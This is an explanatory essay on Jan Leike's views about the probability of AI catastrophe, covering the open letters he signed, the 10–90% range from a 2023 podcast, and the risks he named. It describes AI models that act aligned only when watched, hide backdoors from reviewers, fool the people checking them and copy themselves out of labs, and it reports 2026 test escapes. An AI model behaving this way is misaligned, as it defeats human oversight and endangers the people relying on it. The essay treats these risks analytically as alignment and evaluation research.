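# Jan Leike's stated views on the probability of AI catastrophe

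## Who is Jan Leike, and what has he signed about extinction risk?

Jan Leike is a machine learning researcher who works on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system act as people intend, even when they cannot check what it does. He earned a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory at the Australian National University and later worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. According to *Jan Leike*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, he prototyped reinforcement learning from human feedback at DeepMind. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. In 2021 he moved to OpenAI, where he helped develop InstructGPT and ChatGPT and worked on the alignment of GPT-4. In 2023 he became co-leader of Superalignment, OpenAI's project to solve within four years the alignment of superintelligence, meaning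 AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. He resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic, where he co-leads the Alignment Science team, according to the MATS profile.

A person's "p(doom)" is their estimate of how likely AI is to lead to an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Lists of these estimates give Leike's as 10–90%, a range that comes from a 2023 interview. He has also put his name to public texts about the danger, but readers usually can't infer a probability from them.

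The term p(doom) has no fixed meaning. The news site Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, describes it as a best guess at the probability of an existential catastrophe or doomsday scenario, and adds that some people mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society. This makes estimates from two people at Anthropic hard to compare. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans and put the probability at more than 10% "within the next decade", as Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has given 10–25% for "a catastrophic outcome", which seems to include more kinds of disaster, and Axios reports no end date for his figure. Hubinger could therefore give a probability of 40% for Amodei's outcome without contradicting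 his own estimate.

### The Statement on AI Risk

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence open letter. The *Statement on AI Risk* reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..."

The statement's signatories attracted more notice than its wording. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) highlights the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), and the people who wrote the standard textbook on AI. Philosophers, lawyers, economists, climate scientists and people who study pandemics or nuclear weapons also signed, as did Bill Gates and the musician Grimes, but leaders from Meta did not. The Center checked signatures by email or personal contact, so a listed name is decent evidence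 that the person agreed to sign.

Leike signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which lists him under "AI Scientists" as "Alignment Team Lead, OpenAI". His entry appears in a copy of the statement from 31 May 2023, so he signed at the launch or within about a day of it. His signature did not set him apart from his employer, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, also signed.

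Anyone who signs accepts that AI might cause extinction, that people can reduce the risk, and that doing so should be a global priority. The sentence gives no probability or date and proposes no policy. It also doesn't specify how extinction would happen, for instance whether people would use AI as a weapon or AI systems would escape human control.

Signing the statement doesn't require believing that extinction is likely. With about eight billion people alive, even a 1% chance of extinction from AI means an expected loss of 80 million lives, which would be reason enough to list AI next to pandemics. Estimates vary widely among the people on the Center's list. Axios collected three of them in 2026: 99.99% for Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville; 10–20% for the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton; and 10–25% for Amodei. These may differ from what each man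 believed in May 2023, and Hinton himself calls such numbers wild guesses.

Someone who thought the risk negligible, or who thought that talk of extinction does more harm than good, would be unlikely to sign the statement. But Leike could have signed it whether he put the probability at 10% or 90%.

The sentence that Leike and the others signed made a weaker claim than the publicity around it. The organisers headed their press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which sounds like a claim about the size of the risk. The Decoder, in *Existential risk*, reported a call to take extreme AI risks as seriously as nuclear war. The signed sentence treats both problems as priorities, which does not imply that they are equally likely or equally bad.

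### What critics objected to

Some readers remarked at the time on how little the statement contained. The organisers kept it short to avoid disagreement among the signers, TechYes reported, and defenders added that every extra clause would have lost some signers. The Center explained its purpose in a preamble more than twice as long as the statement, as DW noted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The organisers wrote that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to "open up discussion" and show everyone how many experts shared the concern. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on an effective altruism forum, expressed the hope of moving the subject further into the "overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming extreme.

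A short statement suits that purpose, because a long list of respected names is persuasive in itself and the text only has to avoid putting signers off. But the brevity also makes the list nearly useless for finding out how likely a particular signer thought extinction was.

Other critics argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from damage that AI is already doing. One version of this criticism, aimed at researchers as much as companies, was that people who contribute to present harms, and could do something about them, can sign a sentence about a future catastrophe and change nothing in their own work. The Center for AI Safety had addressed the general worry in its release, calling it "crucial" to deal with the negative effects that people already feel. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, named malicious use and misinformation among the immediate risks and said that industry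 and governments must "also" confront the possibility that future AI systems threaten human existence. He compared the situation to pandemics, which the public had not been thinking about before COVID-19.

Hendrycks is right that a person can care about both, but the critics' point was that the two concerns compete for limited newspaper space and legislators' time. Whether they do is an empirical question.

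The South African technology site htxt observed that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had backed the statement without saying they would stop developing their models. Some commenters suspected an attempt at regulatory capture, in which established companies encourage rules that suit them and that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Defenders replied that most signers were academics with no such stake.

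That is a fair answer about the list as a whole, but it doesn't help with Leike, who worked for OpenAI. Two other points help a little. The sentence contains no call for licences or rules, so on its own it would be an odd way to shut out competitors. Leike had also been doing alignment research since his DeepMind days, years before OpenAI had ChatGPT to protect, so his concern seems to predate the commercial motive, even if that motive later supported the same position.

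### The Superalignment announcement

Five weeks after the statement, Leike and Sutskever made a more specific one in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), dated 5 July. It announced a team that they would lead together, and OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over four years. They wrote that superintelligence "could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction" and that, although it seemed far off, they believed it "could arrive this decade".

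This statement covers a broader range of outcomes than the Center's sentence because it includes disempowerment, which would leave people alive but no longer in charge. Permanent disempowerment would count as an existential catastrophe. The statement also adds a timeframe, but for the arrival of superintelligence rather than for the disaster.

The announcement gives no probability of catastrophe from superintelligence this decade. To calculate one, you would multiply the chance that superintelligence arrives this decade by the chance that it then goes catastrophically wrong before the decade ends, but the announcement uses only the word "could" for each. Chances of 50% and 20% would give 10%, while 95% for both would give about 90%, and either result is consistent with the announcement's wording.

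The announcement does give a reason to worry. Reinforcement learning from human feedback depends on people who can tell good behaviour from bad, and Leike and Sutskever wrote that humans "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". They concluded that existing alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence, and said that nobody at OpenAI had a solution for controlling one. This carries some weight coming from Leike, who had prototyped reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a footnote, they added that models at the time could not successfully detect and undermine supervision during training, but that this might change.

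Their plan was to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good as human experts at alignment research and trusted to do it, and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. To establish that trust, they proposed training with scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people judge AI work they couldn't judge unaided. They would also study how far a model applies what people taught it to tasks that people can't supervise. Next they would automate the search for bad behaviour and for worrying mechanisms inside the model. Finally, they would deliberately train some models to be misaligned and see whether their tests detected them.

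Leike and Sutskever called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and admitted that they might fail, but they were "optimistic that a focused, concerted effort can solve this problem". They said a solution had to include evidence and arguments that would convince other researchers. If they were not very confident in their solution, they hoped their findings would at least let OpenAI and the wider community plan accordingly.

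Reporters differed on whose opinion this was. SiliconANGLE (2023) attributed the warning about extinction to Sutskever and Leike, while Engadget, in *OpenAI is forming a team to rein in superintelligent AI*, attributed the same words to OpenAI. Both attributions are defensible. The post lists Leike and Sutskever as authors, and Leopold Aschenbrenner and others on the team as contributors. But it appeared on the company's site, and the "we" that commits a fifth of the computing power is plainly the company. The post is also a job advertisement, and an employer trying to recruit machine learning experts has reasons to make the problem sound both grave and solvable.

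It seems fair to hold Leike to the factual claims in the announcement, such as the claim that current techniques would not scale. The announcement's balance of fear and confidence is weaker evidence of his private view. Interviews are better evidence of that view because an interviewer can press him on what he means. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview that same month with the AI risk podcast AXRP, he restated the four-year goal in his own words and put the deadline at mid-2027.

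### A later signature

Leike signed another public statement in July 2026, this time as an employee of Anthropic. His name is in the copy of the signatory list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Unlike the 2023 sentence, this statement includes a request that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signers do not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they warn that capabilities may accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

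The letter Leike signed contains neither the word "extinction" nor a probability. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks the danger is extreme, objected to this in comments quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter opens by saying that a good future "is not guaranteed", which Soares called one way of describing a dispute between experts who see a 2–20% chance that AI destroys civilization and experts who see a chance above 90%. Leike's signature does not place him in either group.

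## Where does the 10–90% range come from, and what does it mean?

The range comes from one short reply Leike gave in August 2023, a month after the Superalignment announcement. He was a guest on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. The host, Rob Wiblin, had been asking why Leike was more hopeful about alignment than many people who knew as much about it.

### The exchange

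Wiblin asked Leike for his p(doom), or probability of "a very bad outcome from AI", and whether it had gone up or down over the past year. Leike said he didn't think it was a really useful question and that his answer would depend much more on his current mood than on "any actual property of the world". He said the future could go really well or really badly, and that people, including individual researchers, had a lot of influence over which. He thought it was more important to focus on that influence.

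He then explained that an accurate number is hard to reach because the future could unfold in many ways, and a probability of doom has to "integrate over this large space". In practice that means listing the scenarios, estimating how likely each one is and how likely it is to end in disaster, multiplying the two numbers, and adding up the results. Leike doubted that this would help anyone. He wanted to know how much people could improve things and how best to do so.

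Wiblin didn't press Leike. He said he hadn't spent much time estimating his own number either, but guessed that it was more than 10% and less than 90%. He thought this made it incredibly important to lower the number but left room for hope. Where he fell within the range didn't seem likely to affect his day-to-day decisions much. Leike answered, "That's probably the range I would give too," and went straight back to his reasons for optimism.

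Wiblin chose both numbers, and Leike accepted them with a "probably". If Wiblin had offered 5–80%, Leike might well have agreed to that too. Neither man said what would count as a very bad outcome or by when it would have to happen. Leike also didn't say whether his estimate had been rising or falling, which was the second half of the question.

### How the figure spread

The lists leave out most of this. One online encyclopedia's table of p(doom) estimates gives Leike's as 10–90% without comment, although it has explanatory notes for several other people. It also dates the figure to 12 July 2023, before the interview. The day and month were probably swapped, since the table's references give the same date for Fast Company's *P(doom) is AI's latest apocalypse metric. Here's how to calculate your score* (2023), which appeared on 7 December. The wrong date matters little in itself, but it suggests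 that whoever filled in the row worked from a magazine's round-up and not from the interview.

PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause AI development, includes Leike in its *List of p(doom) values* as "Former alignment lead at OpenAI", again without a note. PauseAI warns on the page that people define doom differently and often leave out the time horizon, and it links each percentage to its source. But the list seems to run from the highest estimate to the lowest, and a range has no obvious place in that order. Leike's entry comes between those of Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, who has said 50%, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whose broadest estimate is 46%, so PauseAI in effect ranks Leike's range as about 50%.

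The fullest version is in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. The page prints Wiblin's guess in brackets above Leike's reply, which shows that Leike was agreeing with someone else's range. But it leaves out that Leike had just said he didn't find the question useful.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, also has a 10–90% entry in the encyclopedia's table, but his range means something different. It comes from a 2022 essay about what would happen if transformative AI arrived very soon. He wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover, in that situation, below 10% or above 90%. He was judging how confident anyone should be about a defined outcome under a stated condition, whereas Leike's reply has neither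 a defined outcome nor a stated condition.

People sometimes link Leike to an older, much lower estimate. In a 2017 profile of AI risk for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin put the risk of "a serious catastrophe caused by machine intelligence" within 100 years at 1–10%. He listed Leike, then at DeepMind, among the people the organisation had spoken to, and a commenter on an effective altruism forum later said the estimate was based on interviews with Leike and the others.

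The 1–10% range is 80,000 Hours' estimate, not Leike's, so the two ranges are not evidence that his estimate rose between 2017 and 2023. It appears in a table where 80,000 Hours scores the scale of the problem, and it begins "We estimate". The list of interviewees is in a separate passage about sources for the whole profile, which also covers funding, careers and objections. Nate Soares is on that list too, and nobody would take 1–10% for his view. In a comment on Joe Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), one critic complained that the range was lower than most specialists believed, and claimed that over 80% of them put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Carlsmith doubted that claim, at least for researchers outside Soares's institute.

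### What the numbers imply

A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The odds at the top of the range are therefore 81 times those at the bottom.

Mood alone probably doesn't explain a spread that wide. Christiano's estimate also varies with his mood, and he wrote in April 2023 that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. In odds, that is roughly from 1 to 2 up to 2 to 1, a factor of about four. Leike's range is so much wider that it presumably also reflects how little he thought anyone could know, and that he was agreeing to a rough guess in conversation. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) makes a similar point about insiders' numbers: within a lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

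The 10–90% range is compatible with many best guesses, so its midpoint of 50% isn't necessarily Leike's. Someone whose best guess is 20% but who can't rule out 80% could accept the range, as could someone whose best guess is 75%. If anything, the interview suggests a best guess in the lower half, because Leike later said his alignment plan was "pretty likely going to work". Even that is weak evidence, since people could still cause a catastrophe with AI systems that do exactly what they ask.

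Leike's range suggests that he considered the danger substantial but thought people had a real chance of avoiding it. *If Anyone Builds It* cites a 2022 survey of 738 attendees of two academic AI conferences, in which 48% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. About half of the attendees therefore gave a figure below Leike's minimum. His maximum is lower than the estimates of people like Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who puts the probability above 95%.

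### Does the position within the range matter?

Wiblin remarked that the exact position in the range hardly affects daily decisions. That claim is worth checking because it is the main excuse for leaving the range so wide.

A research project that cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth would lower it from 10% to 9% at the bottom of the range and from 90% to 81% at the top. The project would be worth nine times as much at the top, because it would reduce the risk by nine percentage points instead of one.

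That assumes the project removes the same share of the risk in both cases, which may be too generous at the top. The risk might be 90% because there are many separate ways to fail, and then fixing one of them leaves most of the danger in place. If the project cuts the *odds* by a tenth instead, it saves about 0.9 points at the bottom of the range and 1.0 at the top, which is practically no difference. (It would save the most in the middle, about 2.6 points at 50%.)

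Wiblin is right about the decision whether to work on alignment under either assumption. Cutting the risk of extinction by even one percentage point would be an enormous benefit, so people can decide to take the job without knowing whether the true benefit is nine times larger.

Whether to halt AI development is less clear. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that even a 5% chance of killing everyone is far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field. For anyone who accepts that, it again makes no difference where in Leike's range the probability falls, since even 10% would be reason to stop. Neither Wiblin nor Leike drew that conclusion.

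Other people think that the benefits of advanced AI, such as cures for diseases, justify taking some risk. Someone who would accept at most a 20% chance of catastrophe would continue at 15% and stop at 60%, so they couldn't decide what to do from a range of 10–90%. The benefit of a pause also depends on the initial risk. If a pause gave researchers enough time to halve the risk, it would lower a 10% risk by five percentage points and a 90% risk by 45, to be weighed against the same delay in getting AI's benefits. Wiblin was talking about his own decisions as a podcast host. The range is much less adequate for a government, or for a researcher deciding whether to work at a company that builds these systems.

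### Could a better estimate answer his objections?

Some critics would prefer no number at all. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) argues that most non-technical people who hear a percentage from someone in charge of alignment assume it is an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no established field has a track record of predicting one. Gold was responding to Evan Hubinger's estimate, but the argument applies to Leike's as well. It is a good argument against printing "10–90%" beside a job title, but a weaker one against estimating, because anyone deciding whether to build or halt these systems relies on some guess about the danger, and an unstated guess is harder to criticise.

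Christiano's 2023 figures show how much a speaker can improve matters just by saying what the numbers refer to. He gave separate estimates for separate outcomes:

- He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. Of this, 15 points were for AI systems that humans build, and seven for a later takeover by the still smarter systems that AI builds.
- He gave 20% for most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounted for 11 points, and other causes, such as more destructive wars, for nine.
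- He gave 46% for humanity having "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years. This adds together the 22% for takeover, the nine points for deaths from other causes and 15 points for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia.

He could thus truthfully have given his p(doom) as 20% or 46%, depending on which outcome he meant. Since Wiblin and Leike didn't define the outcome, their range may be wide partly because the question was unclear.

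Estimating outcomes separately doesn't stop the estimates from varying with mood, and Christiano told readers to treat his numbers as having "0.5 significant figures". He added that only the 15% chance of a takeover by human-built AI had much to do with his day job. In the discussion below his post, he came closer to answering Leike's complaint that a probability doesn't show what people can change. He estimated that the chance of such a takeover would be about 50% with no effort to prevent it. The 35-point difference is a rough measure of how much he expected those efforts to reduce the risk, although he warned that it isn't clear what "no effort" would mean.

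*If Anyone Builds It* asks for estimates of this kind, with a separate probability for each way society might respond. A single high number could reflect a belief that the world can't prevent a catastrophe, or that it can but won't. If people mistake the second belief for the first, they may give up on preventing a disaster they could have avoided.

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity might survive. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In the alignment story, powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying us. In the oversight story, people reliably detect and disable systems that would destroy us. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the probability of doom is the product of the four chances of failure, each estimated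 on the assumption that the earlier stories have already failed. The paper considers a period of a few thousand years and counts extinction, near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as destruction.

They work through the sum for five imaginary people:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Probability of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
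| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

The first four columns give the chance that each story succeeds. The alignment fan's result, for example, is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216. Because the chances multiply, moderate disagreements about each story lead to large differences in the result. The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues also consider someone who gives each story between 5% and 25%, and report a probability of destruction between roughly 24% and 81%. The lower figure looks like an error, since 0.75⁴ is about 32%.

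The method also works in reverse, from Leike's range to the chance that each story succeeds. If all four stories have the same chance, a 10% probability of doom implies about 44% for each, and a 90% probability implies just under 3%. A person who can't say whether a typical survival story has a 3% or a 44% chance will end up with 10–90%. That is a lot of uncertainty, but not an absurd amount for events that nobody has seen.

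The method partly answers Leike's objection about the number of scenarios, because four broad groups are manageable. It is also more useful than a single total for deciding what to do. Someone who puts most of their hope in oversight has a reason to fund tools for catching misaligned systems, while someone who is counting on a ban should think about how to turn an AI accident into political support for one. But mood can now affect four guesses instead of one. If a gloomy mood lowers each of the moderate optimist's four estimates from 50% to 40%, their probability of doom more than doubles, from 6.25% to about 13%.

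People also disagree about whether multiplying stages gives misleading answers. Carlsmith split the argument for catastrophe into six premises and arrived at about 5% by 2070. Some commenters on Carlsmith's report thought this method had lowered the estimate, since a catastrophe could still happen even if one of the premises were false. Another replied that good forecasters often split questions up like this, because people tend to overestimate the chance that something dramatic will happen. The survival stories can err in the other direction, because leaving out any way of surviving makes doom look more likely than it is.

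Carlsmith treated his numbers as tentative. Even after all that work, he gave low and high estimates of 0.1% and 40%, which differ by a factor of more than 600 in odds. Leike's off-the-cuff range of 10–90% is much narrower by the same measure, with a factor of 81.

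## What does he think could go wrong, and how does time matter?

Leike had a low opinion of p(doom) as a number, but in the summer of 2023 he talked in detail about how AI could go badly and what he planned to do about it. Most of this comes from his interviews with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours and Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP.

### The failures he named

Leike's main worry was a model that only pretends to be aligned. He described two AI systems, one that truly wants to do what people intend and another that acts that way only when people are watching. Developers can't tell the two apart by watching them.

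Reinforcement learning from human feedback could produce a model that pretends to be aligned, because people can only reward what looks good to them. A model that writes code might learn not to write bugs, or it might learn not to write bugs that people find. Both lessons fit the training data equally well. In the second case, the model has also learned which bugs people miss, and it could use that knowledge to hide a backdoor. Leike didn't claim that this would happen. When Wiblin asked whether a model that gets away with one lie in ten would come to dislike lying in general or become a more sophisticated liar, Leike said nobody knew, and that one of the best ways to find out was to try it.

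A model might also escape its developer's control by copying itself to computers elsewhere, which Leike called self-exfiltration. It could exploit a security flaw or persuade an employee to help. Staff can switch off or delete a model while it runs in the developer's data centre. In the excerpts in *linkpost for jan leike on self exfiltration*, Leike explains that an escape is probably irreversible because copies are very easy to make and very hard to find. He said in 2023 that GPT-4 couldn't break out. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models got out of test environments and hacked other companies, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, though reaching the internet is a smaller step than setting up a copy there.

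When Wiblin asked about backup plans, Leike listed problems that would remain even if OpenAI aligned its own models perfectly. People could misuse AI, although he thought an aligned system would refuse to help if it could. Another developer could build an unaligned system. And an economy full of aligned systems could still harm people. If each company had AI that faithfully maximised its shareholders' returns, things that people value but companies don't sell, such as clean air, could be neglected, even though nobody wants that result. Leike compared this to global warming, which continues although everyone knows the cause. He told AXRP that such an economy might go wrong while looking good "in all the economic metrics".

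He didn't say how likely each failure was, or whether the economic one could end in extinction. His standard for a good future was "lots and lots of human flourishing", which is much more than survival, so some futures he would call bad wouldn't count as existential catastrophes.

### Why measurement worried him most

Leike told 80,000 Hours that he was "much more worried" about working out precisely how aligned a system is than about making it more aligned. He reasoned that nobody would be keen to deploy a system they knew wanted to take over the world. If developers could measure alignment reliably, they would know when to hold a system back and which changes made it more aligned.

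He gave AXRP an example of what happens without reliable measurements. A company has a powerful system that is "probably fine", but a few experts are still worried. Deploying it would earn a billion dollars a week, so the company agrees to wait a week. The experts run more tests, get inconclusive results and ask for another delay. Each extra week costs another billion, and nobody can produce evidence to settle the argument.

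I find the reasoning persuasive for a system that plainly wants to take over, but less so for milder faults.

Companies often release models with known weaknesses, and Leike pointed out that people could still trick GPT-4 into doing tasks it was supposed to refuse. A company could also run a suspect model internally without releasing it. Leike agreed that a model can cause problems inside a lab, and said that safety reviews need to start before training.

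Leike's answer to the measurement problem was to separate the methods used to make a model more aligned from the methods used to check whether that training worked. If developers train a model on the same test they use to check it, the model may only learn to pass the test. He wanted to reserve interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, mainly for checking. If researchers found signs of a plot inside a model and trained it until the signs disappeared, they would probably just make their tools useless.

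One of his measurements compares the flaws a model can detect with the flaws it reports. Researchers take a piece of code and make a second version with a deliberate flaw. They train one copy of a model to tell the good version from the flawed one, and ask another copy to critique the code. If the first copy detects flaws that the second never mentions, the model has information it isn't passing on. Leike reported in his 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that this gap was surprisingly small, but he found it worrying that it didn't shrink in larger models.

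Under the Superalignment plan, models deliberately misaligned for testing would have a harmless secret goal, such as running a command that does nothing. Leike compared this to hiring someone to break into your building and shake your hand.

### A deadline without a forecast

A listener to 80,000 Hours asked whether Superalignment's four-year goal was roughly when Leike expected artificial general intelligence. He didn't give a date, saying that nobody really knew how things would go but that many people expected systems to become much more capable within a few years. He called four years "kind of a middle ground" because he didn't know how much time there would be and wanted an ambitious deadline that the team could still meet.

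On AXRP he worked backwards from mid-2027. After two years, the team should know which techniques would make an automated alignment researcher trustworthy, with mostly engineering left to do. After three years, that system should be mostly finished, leaving a year to use it to work on aligning superintelligence.

The schedule depended on how fast AI improved. If models were still too weak to do useful research after four years, the project would take longer "for the best reasons", because the danger would be further away too. If superintelligence seemed likely to arrive sooner, the team would have to change its plan. Leike's priority was to have the alignment methods before anyone needed them.

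Filan asked about the worst combination, in which capable models arrive on schedule but the alignment research falls short. Leike said the team would have to tell the public, and then see whether it could get more time or needed a different approach. He admitted this was "a pretty high-level answer".

### Aligning one model at a time

Leike said that perhaps no human alive today could work out how to align a system vastly smarter than humans. He thought people could avoid having to solve that problem directly, by going step by step:

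1. Developers build a model about as good at alignment research as the best humans. Leike expected this to happen whether or not his team helped.
2. Researchers align that model well enough to trust its work, and check it with separate validation methods.
3. They run many copies of it to work out how to align the next, somewhat more capable model, while people review the results.
4. They use the new model to align its successor, and repeat until they reach superintelligence.

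The argument for step 3 is that if humans can align the next model, a system as capable as those humans should be able to as well. But a mistake can carry over from one step to the next. A hypothetical chain of ten steps, each with a 95% chance of going well, would succeed only about 60% of the time. Later checks could catch some of the earlier mistakes, unless one of those mistakes left the model doing the checking misaligned.

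Leike considered a fast takeoff "reasonably likely". In a fast takeoff, AI capabilities rise very rapidly through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces more capable AI systems. He couldn't say how fast it would be, but pointed to game-playing systems such as AlphaGo, which had improved a lot from week to week. In January 2026, he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that recursive self-improvement had begun.

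He thought his plan suited a fast takeoff because human researchers can't speed up the way automated ones can. His team had about 20 people, and he didn't expect it to exceed 100 within the four years. But if AI did 99% of the work, the same people could do about 100 times as much, and at 99.9%, about 1,000 times as much. He imagined automated researchers doing the equivalent of thousands of years of work every week.

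The same automation would speed up the research that makes AI more capable. Leike replied that alignment would gain more because far fewer people worked on it. He also argued in his 2022 essay that automation would let a company move computer chips from capabilities research to alignment research, which is easier than asking people to stop work they find exciting. This could let alignment keep up, but the company would still have to decide to move the chips. Wiblin pointed out that a very fast takeoff would leave little time to carry out any plan. Leike agreed and said this was why preparation had to start early.

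### Would he slow down?

Leike thought a halt would be very hard to arrange. If OpenAI stopped training more capable models, its competitors could carry on. If the five biggest developers all promised to stop, new start-ups would appear. Chips would keep improving, so the cost of training a record-breaking model would keep falling. Someone would therefore have to persuade the chip makers to stop as well, and then their equipment suppliers.

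He didn't rule out getting extra time. He said humanity "can do a lot of things if it really wants to", especially if the situation became frightening. Extra time would be great, he said, but he didn't want a plan that relied on it. He also thought one more person could make a much larger difference in alignment than in capabilities research, because the alignment field was so small. By his count, only three to five people had been working on reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI two years earlier.

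Leike said that if AI became really powerful before alignment methods were ready, that would be the time to say "we should all chill out". The leading laboratories would then have to get together, put more resources into alignment and slow capabilities research. To convince them, his team would need to show that it had tried hard to solve the problem, and publish its attempts and their results. He also wanted governments involved, perhaps through an international body like the one for atomic energy.

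This is a demanding condition. It delays the request until systems are already powerful, when the most money is at stake and agreement is probably hardest. It also requires evidence that alignment has failed, and in Leike's own billion-dollar example the evidence is inconclusive. People who want to arrange a slowdown in advance can reasonably reply that a difficult agreement takes a long time to negotiate, so it makes sense to begin before anyone is sure of needing it.

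### Why he was optimistic

In 2023, Leike told AXRP that he saw an 85% chance that some version of his plan would succeed at aligning superintelligence, up from about 60% a year earlier. His estimate covered a narrower question than p(doom) and wasn't tied to the four-year deadline. When Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market that gave the project a 15% chance, Leike pointed out that the market was about success within four years, which could be much harder.

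Part of his optimism came from the way AI had developed. A few years earlier, very capable AI had seemed likely to come from training agents from scratch in games, and such agents might have become clever without learning much about people. Language models already know a lot about what people value. Wiblin objected that a model can understand what people want without sharing their goals. Leike agreed and called this central to the worry about alignment, but he still thought understanding was an important first step.

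He had also seen reinforcement learning from human feedback work much better than he expected. People preferred a small version of InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which was about 100 times larger. He would have become more pessimistic if researchers had failed to align even the weak systems of the time, so he thought their success should make him somewhat more optimistic.

The plan relies on evaluation being easier than generation. It's easier to choose a good smartphone than to build one, and Leike expected the same to hold for alignment research. AI could then produce the ideas while people concentrate on judging them. In one experiment, AI-written critiques helped people find 50% more flaws in summaries.

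In his 2022 essay, Leike offers peer review at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, as further evidence. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet two committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. But they would have agreed about 62% of the time if each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, and reviewers who agree about a paper can both be wrong.

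### The objections he faced

The most serious objection is that a deceptive model could fool the people checking its research, for example by recommending an alignment technique that looks sound but gives a later system more power. Leike replied that people wouldn't blindly follow the model's advice. They would review and publish its results, other AI tools would monitor its work, and its first task would be to align the next model, which would be well short of superintelligence. Still, he called telling a deceptive system from an aligned one "one of the central problems", and he was describing research he hoped to do rather than a solution.

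Leike's 2022 essay makes a good argument against his own position, that evaluating work may stop being easier than producing it when the author is trying to hide something. For example, if reviewers can't safely run a piece of code, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding a hidden flaw. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Zvi welcomed the resources OpenAI had committed but doubted that the plan made the hard parts of the problem easier.

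Filan asked whether a system good enough to do alignment research would already be dangerous, since it would need to be creative, plan ahead and understand misalignment very well. Leike thought people could give it small tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment for a paper, and combine the results, so the system wouldn't need long-term goals of its own. Filan doubted that anyone could choose a good next experiment without thinking about the larger aim. Leike said that people could describe the aim in the instructions and reward the model for each suggestion without waiting years to see how the project turned out. He considered it an empirical question whether dangerous or useful abilities would appear first.

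Wiblin also raised the objection that automated alignment research might come too late, because escaping from a laboratory and building a bioweapon might be easier for a model. Leike was "pretty optimistic" that models would do a lot of useful alignment work first, but he couldn't be sure, so he wanted to measure their ability to escape. If automated research came too late, he said, his team would probably do much the same work anyway. Better alignment methods would still let people control more capable systems, so a model would have to be more advanced before it could cause a catastrophe.

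Leike said the decision to deploy a model wouldn't be his. OpenAI's non-profit board could refuse a release even when there was a commercial reason to go ahead. He also wanted outside scientists and auditors to judge the evidence, because it is easy to convince yourself that your own work has succeeded. These safeguards are sensible, but they only work if the board is willing to give up the money and the auditors can reliably measure alignment.

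### "Pretty likely" and 90%

Leike called his plan "pretty likely going to work" within moments of accepting a p(doom) range that went up to 90%. But the plan covered only alignment, so the other dangers he named would remain even if it succeeded.

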